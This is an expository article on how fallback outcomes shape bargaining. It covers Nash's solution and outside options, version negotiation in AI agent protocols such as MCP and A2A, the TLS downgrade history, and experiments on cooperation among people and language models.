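# Fallback outcomes when negotiation over a cooperation protocol fails

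## What a fallback is and how it affects a negotiation

Parties that would all gain by cooperating often have to agree first on how to cooperate. An employer and a union both lose from a strike, but they want different wages. Two companies may both profit from a common technical standard while each prefers the one its own engineers wrote. In each case, the parties are looking for a cooperation protocol, a rule that fixes how each party acts, or how they divide the gains, once all of them adopt it. The fallback is what happens if they adopt none. The terms of an expired contract may continue to apply, each party may act for itself, one side may carry out a threat, or a default that the parties agreed on beforehand may take effect.

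The fallback is what the parties get if talks fail. It also affects negotiations that succeed, because no party has reason to accept less than its fallback, and a party with a good fallback can hold out for better terms. The fallback therefore affects each party's bargaining power, meaning the share of the gains it can expect from an agreement. Economists have had a mathematical theory of this effect since 1950.

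### Two agents, two protocols

Agents 1 and 2 (people, firms or computer programs) must choose between two protocols. Protocol A pays 3 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, written (3, 1), and protocol B pays (1, 3). The agents may also agree on a lottery that selects A with probability p and B otherwise, which is worth 1 + 2p to agent 1 and 3 − 2p to agent 2 on average. These two averages add up to 4 for any p. Adding the two agents' payoffs makes little sense without a common unit, so it helps to think of the payoffs as money and to assume that each agent cares only about the average amount it receives.

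An outcome is efficient if no other available outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other. Here A, B and all the lotteries between them are efficient. On a graph with agent 1's payoff on one axis and agent 2's on the other, these outcomes form a straight line from (1, 3) to (3, 1), called the efficient frontier. If negotiation fails, the agents receive the fallback payoffs d = (d1, d2), a point below that line called the disagreement point.

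*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives an answer to which point on the line the two bargainers should expect to agree on, and most later work starts from it. Nash assumed that the bargainers are rational and equally skilled, that they know each other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. (The last condition leaves out threats, which Nash added in 1953.) He then measured each bargainer's gains relative to the outcome without cooperation. In his example, Bill and Jack may swap belongings, and without a deal each keeps what he has. In the deal Nash derived, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60, and no other swap has a larger product.

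This is the Nash bargaining solution: of all the outcomes that are at least as good as d for both parties, they agree on the one that maximises

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2),

where u1 and u2 are the payoffs from the agreement.

Nash derived the rule of maximizing the product of the parties' gains from four conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet. The solution must be efficient, meaning that no other available outcome is better for both parties. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both must gain equally. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen must not change their choice. Nor must changing the scale of one party's satisfaction, since satisfaction has no natural unit. We can therefore rescale both parties' gains so that the outcome with the largest product has gains (1, 1). No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because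 some lottery between such an outcome and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the options therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line where gains add up to 2. If everything in that square were available, symmetry and efficiency would select (1, 1). Limiting the square to the real options removes only outcomes that the parties would not have chosen, so they still choose (1, 1).

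In the running example u2 = 4 − u1, and the product becomes (u1 − d1)(4 − u1 − d2). Its derivative with respect to u1 is 4 − u1 − d2 − (u1 − d1), which is zero when

u1 = (4 + d1 − d2)/2.

Agent 2 gets the rest, (4 − d1 + d2)/2. The same result follows without calculus, because an agreement creates a surplus of 4 − d1 − d2 over the fallback and each agent receives its disagreement payoff plus half of that surplus. The formula applies only when it gives both agents payoffs between 1 and 3, since no protocol or lottery gives either agent a payoff outside that range. For example, at d = (2.5, 0) it gives agent 1 a payoff of 3.25, which is not available, so the agents adopt protocol A.

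### Three fallbacks compared

Suppose first that without a protocol the agents return to the base game, the original interaction with no protocol, and both defect, each taking what it can at the other's expense. Each then gets 0. With this fallback, the formula gives (2, 2), which the agents can reach by tossing a coin to choose between A and B.

Now suppose that if negotiation fails, an old arrangement continues instead, which pays agent 1 one unit and agent 2 nothing. Agent 1 can then expect 2.5 and agent 2 only 1.5, which corresponds to a lottery that selects A three times in four. Agent 2 bargains as well as before and its own fallback still pays 0, but it gets less because agent 1 now loses less if negotiation fails.

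Finally, let the agents have fixed a default scheme in advance that pays each of them 1. The agreement is (2, 2) again.

| Fallback | Disagreement point | Expected agreement | Joint loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Status quo that favours agent 1 | (1, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) | 3 |
| Default scheme fixed in advance | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 |

The division depends on the difference d1 − d2, and the loss if talks fail is 4 − (d1 + d2). A change in the fallback can therefore make the loss much smaller without shifting the division, as the step from mutual defection to the default scheme does. It can also shift the division without changing the loss. For example, the loss is 2 whether the fallback is worth (1, 1) or (1.5, 0.5), but with the second, agent 1 gets an agreement worth 2.5.

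On the graph, the agreement lies where a line rising at 45 degrees from d meets the frontier. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are on the same line, so they give the same agreement. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) turns this observation into a formal requirement that moving the disagreement point towards the agreed point should leave the agreed point unchanged. The paper uses the requirement to characterise solutions that fix the ratio of the parties' gains. In the running example, the Nash solution is one of these, since both agents gain the same amount.

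It also follows that agents 1 and 2 have the same amount to lose from failure in the status-quo case. Agent 1 would fall from 2.5 to 1 and agent 2 from 1.5 to 0, a loss of 1.5 each, because the agreement already gives agent 1 more for its better fallback.

An agent gains half a unit in the agreement for each unit it adds to its own disagreement payoff or takes away from the other agent's, which is why threats can work. More generally, a bargaining solution is called disagreement-point monotonic if raising one party's disagreement payoff raises that party's payoff in the agreement, with the others' disagreement payoffs and the set of possible agreements held fixed. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that the best-known bargaining solutions all have this property. He also tested a stricter property, that no other party gains,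 and found that it does not hold in general. It always holds for two parties on an efficient frontier, since one can gain only at the other's expense, but a third party can receive part of the benefit. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, point out that negotiation manuals likewise advise people to improve their best alternative to a negotiated agreement before negotiating.

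### Where the simple rule stops working

The clean split between difference and sum depends on the frontier being straight and on its slope. Suppose protocol A gave payoffs of (5, 1) instead of (3, 1). Agent 1 would then gain two units for each unit agent 2 gave up. The efficient payoffs would satisfy u1 + 2u2 = 7, and the Nash solution with a fallback of (0, 0) would be (3.5, 1.75). If both disagreement payoffs rose to 1, the solution would become (3, 2). Agent 1 would lose half a unit even though the difference d1 − d2 is zero in both cases. On this straight frontier, the rule can be repaired by measuring agent 1's payoffs in units twice as large. On a curved frontier, the rate at which one agent's payoff trades against the other's changes from point to point, so no single change of units works, and an improvement in the fallback that looks even-handed may favour one side.

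Straight frontiers are more common than they might seem. Van Damme and Lang mention two situations that produce them. In one, the parties disagree over which of two alternatives to choose and can settle on a lottery between them. In the other, they can compensate each other in money.

A more serious limitation is that the formula requires both agents to know d. Van Damme and Lang studied the case in which each agent knows only its own disagreement payoff, but both know that some agreement would be better for both. They proved that on a straight frontier, if every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible, any procedure that always ends in an efficient agreement must give an agent the same expected payoff whatever its fallback is worth. The reason is simplest when the two fallbacks are statistically independent. If the procedure gave more to an agent that reports a good fallback, every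 agent would report one, because the procedure never ends in disagreement and so no agent would ever have to live on the fallback it claimed. Surprisingly, they show that the result also holds when the fallbacks are correlated. In the running example, agents with private fallbacks therefore cannot have both certain agreement and a division that responds to the fallbacks.

When there is private information, a better fallback can even leave a negotiator worse off. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer values a good. A buyer with a low valuation can reveal it by delaying her response. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, that signal becomes harder to send. Buyers with high valuations are then no longer certain to accept at once, and the seller ends up with less than if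 he had no outside option.

### What "no agreement" means

Nash's 1950 theory takes d as given and leaves out the negotiation itself. This makes it hard to apply, because talks can fail in more than one way and each way may have its own payoffs. Economists addressed this by modeling the negotiation as a sequence of moves in which one agent makes an offer, the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer, and so on without a fixed end.

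*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons why bargainers who exchange offers might settle, impatience and fear that something will end the talks. In both models, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle between one offer and the next becomes negligible, but each model uses a different disagreement point in the formula. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey, adds a bargainer's decision to leave and explains where each kind of failure enters the analysis.

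In a **permanent stalemate**, the agents refuse each other's offers forever. If impatience drives them to settle, d is what they receive while they are still arguing. In a wage dispute, d is the income of the two sides during the strike. Patience also affects the split, because an agent's weight in the bargain is inversely proportional to the rate at which it discounts the future. If agent 2 discounts twice as fast as agent 1, agent 1 gets two thirds of the gains.

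**Random breakdown.** An outside event may end the talks after any refusal. If this risk outweighs impatience, d is what the agents receive after the breakdown, differences in patience no longer matter, and the agents divide the gains equally, as in Nash's original theory. Real negotiations may involve both impatience and the risk of breakdown, and the survey gives a formula for this case. If stalemate is worth 0 and breakdown is worth b_i to agent i, the disagreement payoff is λb_i/(λ + ρ_i), where λ is the breakdown rate and ρ_i is agent i's discount rate. When the two rates are equal, the disagreement payoff is half of b_i.

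An agent has an **outside option** if it can leave the negotiation and deal with somebody else. The analysis of the offers implies that this option should matter only if it is worth more than what its holder would get from the bargain anyway. Writing its value into d gives a different result, though Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) remark in *An outside option experiment* that economists often did so "naively".

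To see why, return to mutual defection at (0, 0), where each agent can expect 2, and suppose agent 1 has a standing offer from a third party worth 1. Agent 1 will not leave for 1 when staying brings it 2, and agent 2 knows this and can ignore any talk of leaving. The agreement remains (2, 2), whereas using the offer as d1 in the formula would give agent 1 a payoff of 2.5. If the offer is worth 2.4 instead, agent 1 would leave for it, so agent 2 has to match it but need not exceed it, and the agreement is (2.4, 1.6). Using 2.4 as d1 would give agent 1 a payoff of 3.2, more than even protocol A would give it. If both agents had outside offers worth more than 2, there would be no agreement, since together they would want more than the 4 available.

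The effect of a fallback of (1, 0) depends on when agent 1 receives its payoff of 1. If agent 1 keeps receiving it from the old arrangement during the talks, it belongs in the disagreement point and changes the division to (2.5, 1.5). If agent 1 must leave the talks to get it, the division does not change. A complete description of a fallback therefore includes both the payoffs and when the agents receive them.

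The result is somewhat fragile, according to the survey itself. It assumes that an agent can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. If an agent can instead leave right after the other side refuses, as in a telephone negotiation, it can present an offer as final. There are then several equilibria (combinations of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone), and the other side believes the threat to leave in only some of them. The survey also calls it "worrying" that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached very different conclusions using a model that was not strictly comparable.

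The payoffs during a stalemate can also depend on how the agents behave. In Busch and Wen's (1995) *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the bargainers play a game in every period before they agree, and that game determines what they earn in the meantime. The negotiation can then have several equilibria, whereas the basic model has one. How the agents play the base game becomes part of the dispute, so one has to know how they would play it as well as what the game is.

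When agents do not negotiate, it is unclear what disagreement means. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies compromise between distant agents that cannot communicate and can only reason about what agents similar to themselves will do. A natural candidate for d is the equilibrium they would play if each pursued its own values. Another is the outcome of a game in which they choose their fallback actions to improve their bargaining position. Treutlein does not choose between these two definitions.

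### A floor for the fallback

Some fallbacks leave a party worse off than if it had given in completely. This happens when the fallback gives the party less than its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. The Pareto meet minimum (PMM) lists this lowest payoff for each party. In the running example, agent 1's lowest payoff is 1, under protocol B, and agent 2's is 1, under protocol A. Lotteries between the two protocols never give either agent less, so the PMM is (1, 1).

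The PMM does not depend on the fallback, so any proposed fallback can be compared with it. Mutual defection leaves both agents below the PMM, because each gets 0 but could have had 1 by accepting the other's preferred protocol. The status quo at (1, 0) leaves only agent 2 below it, and the default scheme gives both agents exactly the PMM. The default scheme is still wasteful, since it yields 2 units in total where an agreement yields 4. But every efficient outcome is at least as good for both agents as (1, 1), so both can accept (1, 1) as a fallback while agent 1 continues to demand protocol A and agent 2 continues to demand B.

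The idea goes back to Rabin's *A Model of Pre-Game Communication* (1994). Rabin showed that if two players talk for long enough before they play, then in every equilibrium each receives at least its payoff from the efficient equilibrium it likes least. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equilibrium, which means that each player correctly foresees what the other will do.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, drop that assumption and describe a case with the same payoffs as the running example. Two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting for the people they work for. One time slot is worth (3, 1), another (1, 3) and a third (1, 1). If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. If each assistant thinks the other will probably yield to a firm demand, its best choice given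 that belief is to insist on its own favourite slot. Both then insist and get 0, even though the third slot was available and would have given each of them 1.

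## What AI agents do today when they share no communication protocol

The two assistants in the meeting example could send each other proposals. Agents built by different developers may not be able to, because they first need a communication protocol, a shared set of rules for the format and order of their messages. Finding one is itself a small cooperation problem, since both sides gain from understanding each other but each would rather the other adapt. Under current specifications, agents with no protocol in common don't interact, fall back to an older version of a protocol, or use a slower language that both understand.

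Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let one agent delegate work to another. In both protocols, a client sends requests and a server answers them.

### No interaction

In the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), 2026-07-28, every request states the protocol version it uses (*Versioning and Compatibility*, 2026). A server that does not support that version must return an error listing the versions it does support. The client should retry with a version they share or, if there is none, report the error to its user. The server returns the same error whether it does not recognize the version or its operator has chosen not to support it, so the client cannot tell whether the server is unable or unwilling to use that version.

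Under the previous revision, dated 2025-11-25, the client proposed a version, preferably its latest. A server that did not support it had to answer with another version, preferably its own latest, and a client that could not use that one was supposed to disconnect (Model Context Protocol, *Lifecycle*, 2025). Negotiation could fail even when the two had a version in common. Suppose the client supports versions 1 and 3 and the server supports 1 and 2. The client proposes 3, the server answers with 2, and the client disconnects, although both could have used version 1. Under the 2026 rule, the client sees the server's whole list and can choose version 1.

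The 2026 revision also created a new incompatibility. It removed the handshake, the exchange of messages that opened every earlier connection, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Software that supports only the handshake versions cannot work with software that supports only the new one, whichever is the client. They can connect if either side supports both kinds of version.

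This gives developers a choice much like the one between protocols A and B. Suppose a connection is worth 3 to each side, and supporting both generations lowers a developer's payoff by 2. If only the server's developer does the work, the client's side gets 3 and the server's side gets 1. If only the client's developer does it, the payoffs are reversed. Each side gets 1 if both do it and 0 if neither does. With these invented numbers, each developer does better when the other does the work, so each might wait. The example leaves out substitutes. A client that can find the same tool elsewhere loses little when a connection fails, so the server's operator has more reason to adapt.

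A2A, whose version 1.0 text was finalized on March 12, 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), has a similar failure rule. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its addresses in order of preference, with the protocol version and message format for each. The client uses the first entry it can handle, and if it can handle none, the two do not interact. Requests also carry a version number, and A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent that does not support that version to answer with a VersionNotSupportedError.

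Such a failure first affects the client's user, who gets an error message instead of a completed task. The server's operator loses the use or sale of the service, perhaps without noticing. The user often can't fix the problem. An old MCP client can't switch to a version released after it, so either its developer must update it or the server's operator must keep supporting the old version. Ghumare's fix for A2A is also made on the server, whose operator can add an entry for version 0.3 to the agent card and turn on a compatibility setting.

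Whether operators support the protocol version another agent uses depends on what they stand to lose. *MCP server does not recognize Gemini protocol version 2025-11-25*, an entry in GitLab's issue tracker, reports that GitLab's server rejected a client for Google's Gemini models because the client used the 2025-11-25 version and the server supported only two older ones. The entry proposes that GitLab add the new version. By contrast, an A2A library for Java dropped compatibility with the 0.3 series in its first alpha release for version 1.0. Quarkus's release announcement described this as a deliberate decision to avoid carrying old code forward. The decision saves the library's developers work but leaves anyone who still runs a 0.3 agent to deal with the incompatibility.

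### An older version

If one side supports both generations of a protocol, the agents can usually continue with the older one. The Model Context Protocol's Python guide, *Protocol versions*, describes a client that does this by default. The client first sends a query in the new format. If an old server returns an error, the client starts the old handshake and accepts whichever version results. A2A similarly treats a request without a version number as version 0.3. This suits old clients, but if a developer forgets to include the number in a new client, its requests are also treated as version 0.3.

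MCP has a comparable rule for optional extensions. If only one side supports an extension, that side must either fall back to the core protocol or reject the request with an error. The core protocol is therefore a default that both sides accepted when they adopted MCP.

Falling back to an older version keeps the connection from failing for the old client's user, but somebody has to maintain the extra code, and the newer side loses features. Some developers would rather have no connection than fall back. The Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* guide for TypeScript describes how a developer can "pin" a client to one version, so that it refuses to connect to a server that does not offer that version. If many important clients did this, server operators would have a strong reason to upgrade, but a single minor client that does it mostly just loses access to old servers.

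### A fallback that rewarded failure

An old version can also be less secure, as happened with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts most web traffic. TLS has long had the client send the newest version it supports and the server choose one that both can use. Some servers, however, dropped the connection when they received a version number they didn't recognize. To keep those sites accessible, browser developers made browsers retry with older and older versions, down to SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS from 1996.

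When a browser's first connection attempt failed, it could not determine whether the cause was a faulty server, an unreliable network or an attacker interfering with the traffic, and it retried with a weaker version of the protocol in every case. The retry gave attackers a reason to make the first attempt fail, because interference that would otherwise only have broken the connection could now produce one they knew how to exploit.

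In October 2014, Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google disclosed POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0 that exploited this fallback. It put users at risk even when their browser and the server both supported a more secure version. The failed negotiation benefited an attacker who could cause it, not the browser or the server.

Möller and Adam Langley published a remedy in April 2015 as RFC 7507, one of the numbered documents that set internet standards. A browser that retries with an older version attaches a marker to the request. If the server supports a newer version than the one requested, it refuses the connection, because the first attempt should have worked. An old server ignores the marker and the connection goes ahead. An attacker who causes a failure between an up-to-date browser and server can then once again only break the connection.

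The remedy meant that an ordinary network fault could also lead to a refusal, and it worked only if both the browser and the server had adopted it. In 2021 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, formally retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1 and made RFC 7507 obsolete.

MCP clients that support both generations of the protocol face a milder form of the browser's problem, because they too have to infer from a failure that the server is old. Over the web, the client has to inspect the error before it falls back. If it recognises an error from the new protocol, it retries with a version on the server's list instead of starting the old handshake. When the server runs as a local process, a time-out is enough to trigger the old handshake. A time-out is weak evidence that the server is old, but outsiders have fewer chances to interfere with a local process than with web traffic.

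### A slower common language

Agents that run on large language models can also write to each other in ordinary language. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro et al., 2024) introduces Agora, in which agents use fixed routines for frequent exchanges and natural language for rare ones. If two agents expect to send many messages of the same kind, their models can write a plain-text description of a format, called a protocol document, and then write code that handles it. An agent that has no routine for a task can still use natural language.

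Falling back to natural language keeps the agents in contact, but every message costs more because a language model has to interpret it, whereas simple code could process a message in an agreed format. In a demonstration with 100 agents, Marro and colleagues found that communicating only in natural language cost about five times as much as using Agora. The agent that handles the most messages loses the most money by staying with natural language, so it has the most reason to accept a format that the other side proposes, while an agent that sends one message a month loses little by refusing.

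Agents that communicate in natural language may also misunderstand each other. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of language-model agents with older multi-agent systems, describes natural language as very flexible but prone to ambiguity, which formal agent languages were meant to reduce.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project, lets agents choose a communication protocol by negotiating in natural language. In the design described in its 2025 white paper, one agent proposes a protocol for the task, the other may suggest changes, and once they agree, they generate and test the code to run it. The negotiation can also end in a rejection or a time-out, leaving the agents with no negotiated protocol for the task. Negotiating takes time and computation whether or not it succeeds, so an agent that expects only a brief exchange has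 reason to accept an existing protocol, even one that suits it less well.

Both fallbacks require prior agreement between the agents. Agora agents must share a basic message format before they can fall back on natural language, and ANP agents must share rules for negotiating. If an agent supports neither, the outcome is again no interaction.

### What the protocols do not settle

All four protocols specify how agents communicate, but they don't specify how agents divide gains or bind agents to their promises. Two agents that use A2A 1.0 can exchange offers about protocols A and B from the running example, but nothing in A2A determines whether they settle on (3, 1) or (1, 3), or what they do if they reject each other's offers. A2A can record a task as rejected or failed, but the payoffs that follow depend on the situation outside the protocol.

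*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about MCP and A2A and proposes an addition to A2A for bargaining. The addition defines messages for making an offer, accepting one and leaving the talks, and it fixes a deadline when the task begins. A program between the agents would check that each message follows the rules. This would make it clearer when talks have failed, but would not settle what each party gets afterwards.

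They also tested how often language models reach agreement. Two agents had to divide 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other valued B twice as much as A. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a joint value of 400, while splitting both goods equally yields 300, or 75 percent of the maximum. If the agents reached no deal, the joint value was zero.

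The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, both well behind the best models of 2026. Each negotiated 30 times under each set of rules. Without a fixed message format, Llama 3.1 reached a recorded agreement in 27 of 30 trials (90 percent) and Llama 4 Scout in 28 (93.3 percent). With the format, both reached one in all 30, with or without the checking program. The agreements were not especially good. Llama 3.1's agreements averaged 75.3 percent of the maximum joint value without the format, hardly more than an equal split, and 75.8 percent with it. Llama 4 Scout improved more, from 76.1 to 83.5 percent.

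The experiment provides little evidence about A2A or MCP in operation, because the test code printed in the paper calls the language model directly without sending messages over either protocol. It also doesn't show how a fallback affects the division of gains, because failure always counted as zero and the results give only the joint value.

In a second task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they reached agreement in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao treat this as a failed experiment. The agents had to settle on exactly the same assignment within six rounds, and a programming error gave them the same strict instructions in the supposedly unstructured condition.

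In two of the three trials without a fixed format that were scored as failures to agree, the Llama 3.1 agents had in fact agreed. In one, an agent confirmed the division without using the word "ACCEPT". In the other, an agent put the word on the same line as the numbers, where the scoring program did not look for it. In the third trial, an agent made a new proposal and accepted it in the same message. If software that carries out agreements made the same mistake as the scoring program, two agents could end up with the fallback after agreeing on something better.

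## Experiments in which the fallback is to carry on without an agreement

In Albayaydh and Zhao's negotiations, agents that reached no deal got nothing. Parties that fail to agree can often do better, because they can carry on as before or deal with someone else. The value of these fallbacks depends partly on how the parties treat each other after talks fail.

### Voting down an institution

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let groups of four people decide whether to bind themselves to cooperate. In each round, every player received 20 points and could put some of them into a common fund. Each point in the fund paid 0.4 points to every player in the group, including those who contributed nothing. A player who contributed a point therefore lost 0.6 points, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each player ended the round with 20 points if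 nobody contributed and 32 if everybody contributed everything. In a second version, each point in the fund paid 0.65 points to every player, so full contribution left each with 52.

Before contributing, the players could set up an institution. Each player first decided whether to volunteer for it. The volunteers then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to set it up. If all of them voted yes, they had to contribute all 20 points and shared a cost of 2 points, while the other players could contribute any amount. Otherwise, the whole group played the ordinary game.

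At the University of Amsterdam, 88 people played this game for 20 rounds, always with the same group, half of them in each version. Another 76 people played the ordinary game with no institution on offer. With a return of 0.4, every group had at least one volunteer in every round, and an institution formed in 95 of 220 cases (43 percent). With a return of 0.65, one formed in 132 of the 216 cases in which somebody volunteered (61 percent). The number of volunteers made a large difference to the vote:

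| Volunteers | Institutions formed, return of 0.4 | Institutions formed, return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 18 |
| 2 | 1 of 34 | 15 of 40 |
| 3 | 15 of 65 | 22 of 59 |
| 4 | 79 of 114 | 90 of 99 |

With a return of 0.4, an institution of two would have given each member only 15 points, less than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed, which explains some of the refusals. An institution of three would have given each member 23.3 points, but the volunteers still voted it down 50 times out of 65. The fourth player, who could contribute nothing and still collect from the fund, would have had 44.

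Kosfeld and colleagues think the volunteers refused because they found it unfair to pay for somebody else's free ride. Another explanation they considered, that the players had wanted a small institution and misjudged how many others would volunteer, seems unlikely because volunteers on average thought it 65 percent likely that all four would take part (61 percent with the higher return). The volunteers also accepted institutions of three more often when the return was higher, which fits the fairness explanation because refusing then costs more money while the earnings gap between members and the outsider stays the same.

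When all four players volunteered, the remaining refusals mostly disappeared with practice. With a return of 0.4, they approved 94 percent of these institutions in the last five rounds.

Fairness may not be the only reason for the no votes. The same four people played together for 20 rounds, so voting no could also pressure the outsider to join next time. The fallback may also have been better than the theory assumed, because people kept contributing without an institution. With a return of 0.4, they contributed 4.2 points on average after failing to form one, which gave the average player 22.5 points. By refusing an institution of three, the volunteers could roughly halve the outsider's payoff of 44 points while losing less than one point each. With a return of 0.65, contributions without an institution averaged 8.5 points and payoffs 33.6, whereas an institution of two would have given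 each member only 25 if the outsiders contributed nothing. These comparisons are rough, since volunteers may contribute more than the average player when there is no institution and therefore earn less.

The loss was much larger when the players could have formed an institution of four. Each member of such an institution earned 31.5 points with the lower return and 51.5 with the higher one, about 9 and 18 points more than the average player got without an institution. Unanimity made this loss hard to avoid once a group had started to doubt that the vote would pass. A volunteer who expects someone else to vote no gains nothing by voting yes, so there is always an equilibrium in which the institution fails.

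A failed attempt may also make the fallback worse. Players who never had the chance to form an institution contributed 5.0 points on average with the lower return and 12.4 with the higher one, compared with 4.2 and 8.5 in rounds where players had the chance but no institution formed. The first difference could easily be chance, and the second was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The groups that failed to agree may also have been the ones that would have contributed little anyway. Overall, having the option still raised average contributions, from 5.0 to 10.6 points with the lower return and from 12.4 to 14.1 with the higher one, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

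### An option to leave the talks

All players in these groups faced the same ordinary game, so the experiment does not show what happens when one party has a better fallback than another. Binmore and colleagues tested this by having pairs divide a sum when one member had an outside option of varying size.

They compared the two ways of treating an outside option from the running example. Split-the-difference uses its value as the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula, while deal-me-out ignores it unless it exceeds the holder's ordinary share. Suppose the sum is 10. The holder's predicted share is then:

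| Value of the outside option | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 |

The data favored deal-me-out. This is somewhat surprising, because a holder with an option worth 4 would lose only 1 from a breakdown compared with an equal split, while the other player would lose 5. But the holder would still lose by leaving, so the option doesn't change the division, even though it reduces the joint loss from 10 to 6 if negotiation breaks down.

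This result is hard to interpret because deal-me-out predicts an equal split for any option worth less than half the sum, and people may agree on an equal split simply because they think it fair. Options worth more than half are therefore more informative. A self-interested player with an option worth 6 would not accept an equal split, and one theory predicts that this player gets 6 while the other predicts 8.

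In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), one bargainer's disagreement payoff exceeded half the sum being divided about a quarter of the time. Participants had earned these payoffs, which might have made them more willing to insist on them, but they still made less use of a strong position than theory predicts. Because these were disagreement payoffs, they should have affected the division even when they were small. Nash's formula may therefore overstate how much people gain from a better fallback, which is a separate issue from which fallbacks belong in the formula.

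A broader experiment by Kahn and Munighan (1993), *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, also gave less support to the strategic theory. It varied the outside option, the cost of delay, the risk that the talks would end and who moved first. The data largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, and many bargainers left gains unrealized. Players without an outside option asked for more than the theory predicts, and players with one seemed to expect this. The theory did better at explaining differences between conditions, as behavior tended to differ more where the predicted difference was larger.

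### Language models with and without a mechanism

Language models seem to cooperate less than people when they have no agreement. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which self-interested players end up defecting, although all would do better if all cooperated. Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game much like the one in Amsterdam. The others were the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers have a reason to undercut each other's prices, and the trust game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner who may keep the returns. The researchers instructed each model to maximize its own points.

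The models played each game once with no mechanism for cooperation, and also under several mechanisms:

- With repetition, they played the same partner over many rounds.
- With reputation, they met new partners in each round and could see what those partners had done before. A fuller version also gave the history of the partners' earlier partners.
- A mediator acted for every player that delegated its decision to it, following a plan that all players knew in advance.
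- A contract specified payments between players that depended on what they did.

The table gives each model's average payoff over the four games and all combinations of opponents. A player gets 0 if everybody defects and 1 if everybody cooperates. The reputation column gives the simpler version.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
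| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the models realized 7 percent of the possible gains from cooperation on average, compared with 80 percent under contracts. All of them except GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, which raised the other players' payoffs, but it got less than it would have if everybody had defected. Under contracts, a player's payoff can exceed 1 because players can pay each other. The fuller version of reputation was the least effective mechanism, averaging 0.23.

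Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell to 0.02 because the more cooperative models lost their users. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to 0.99 or more. The payoff lost by having no mechanism would therefore grow as users switched to higher-earning models.

The models in the baseline had nothing to negotiate about, like the people in Amsterdam who never had the chance to form an institution, so a low payoff there is not the result of a failed negotiation. The researchers imposed repetition and reputation on the models. Only mediators and contracts required the models' consent. Each model proposed a mediator or a contract, then voted for as many proposals as it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each model could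 then decide whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

A model could therefore still refuse, and the players would then return to the ordinary game. The averages for contracts include these cases, so they don't show how models behave after a refusal, and there were probably too few refusals to learn much about it. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time, and all players accepted the winning contract even more often. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism except the simpler version of reputation can support cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, one in which no player would gain by changing its plan at any stage. But theory did not guarantee that the players would agree, because there is also such an equilibrium in which everybody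 rejects the contract and defects.

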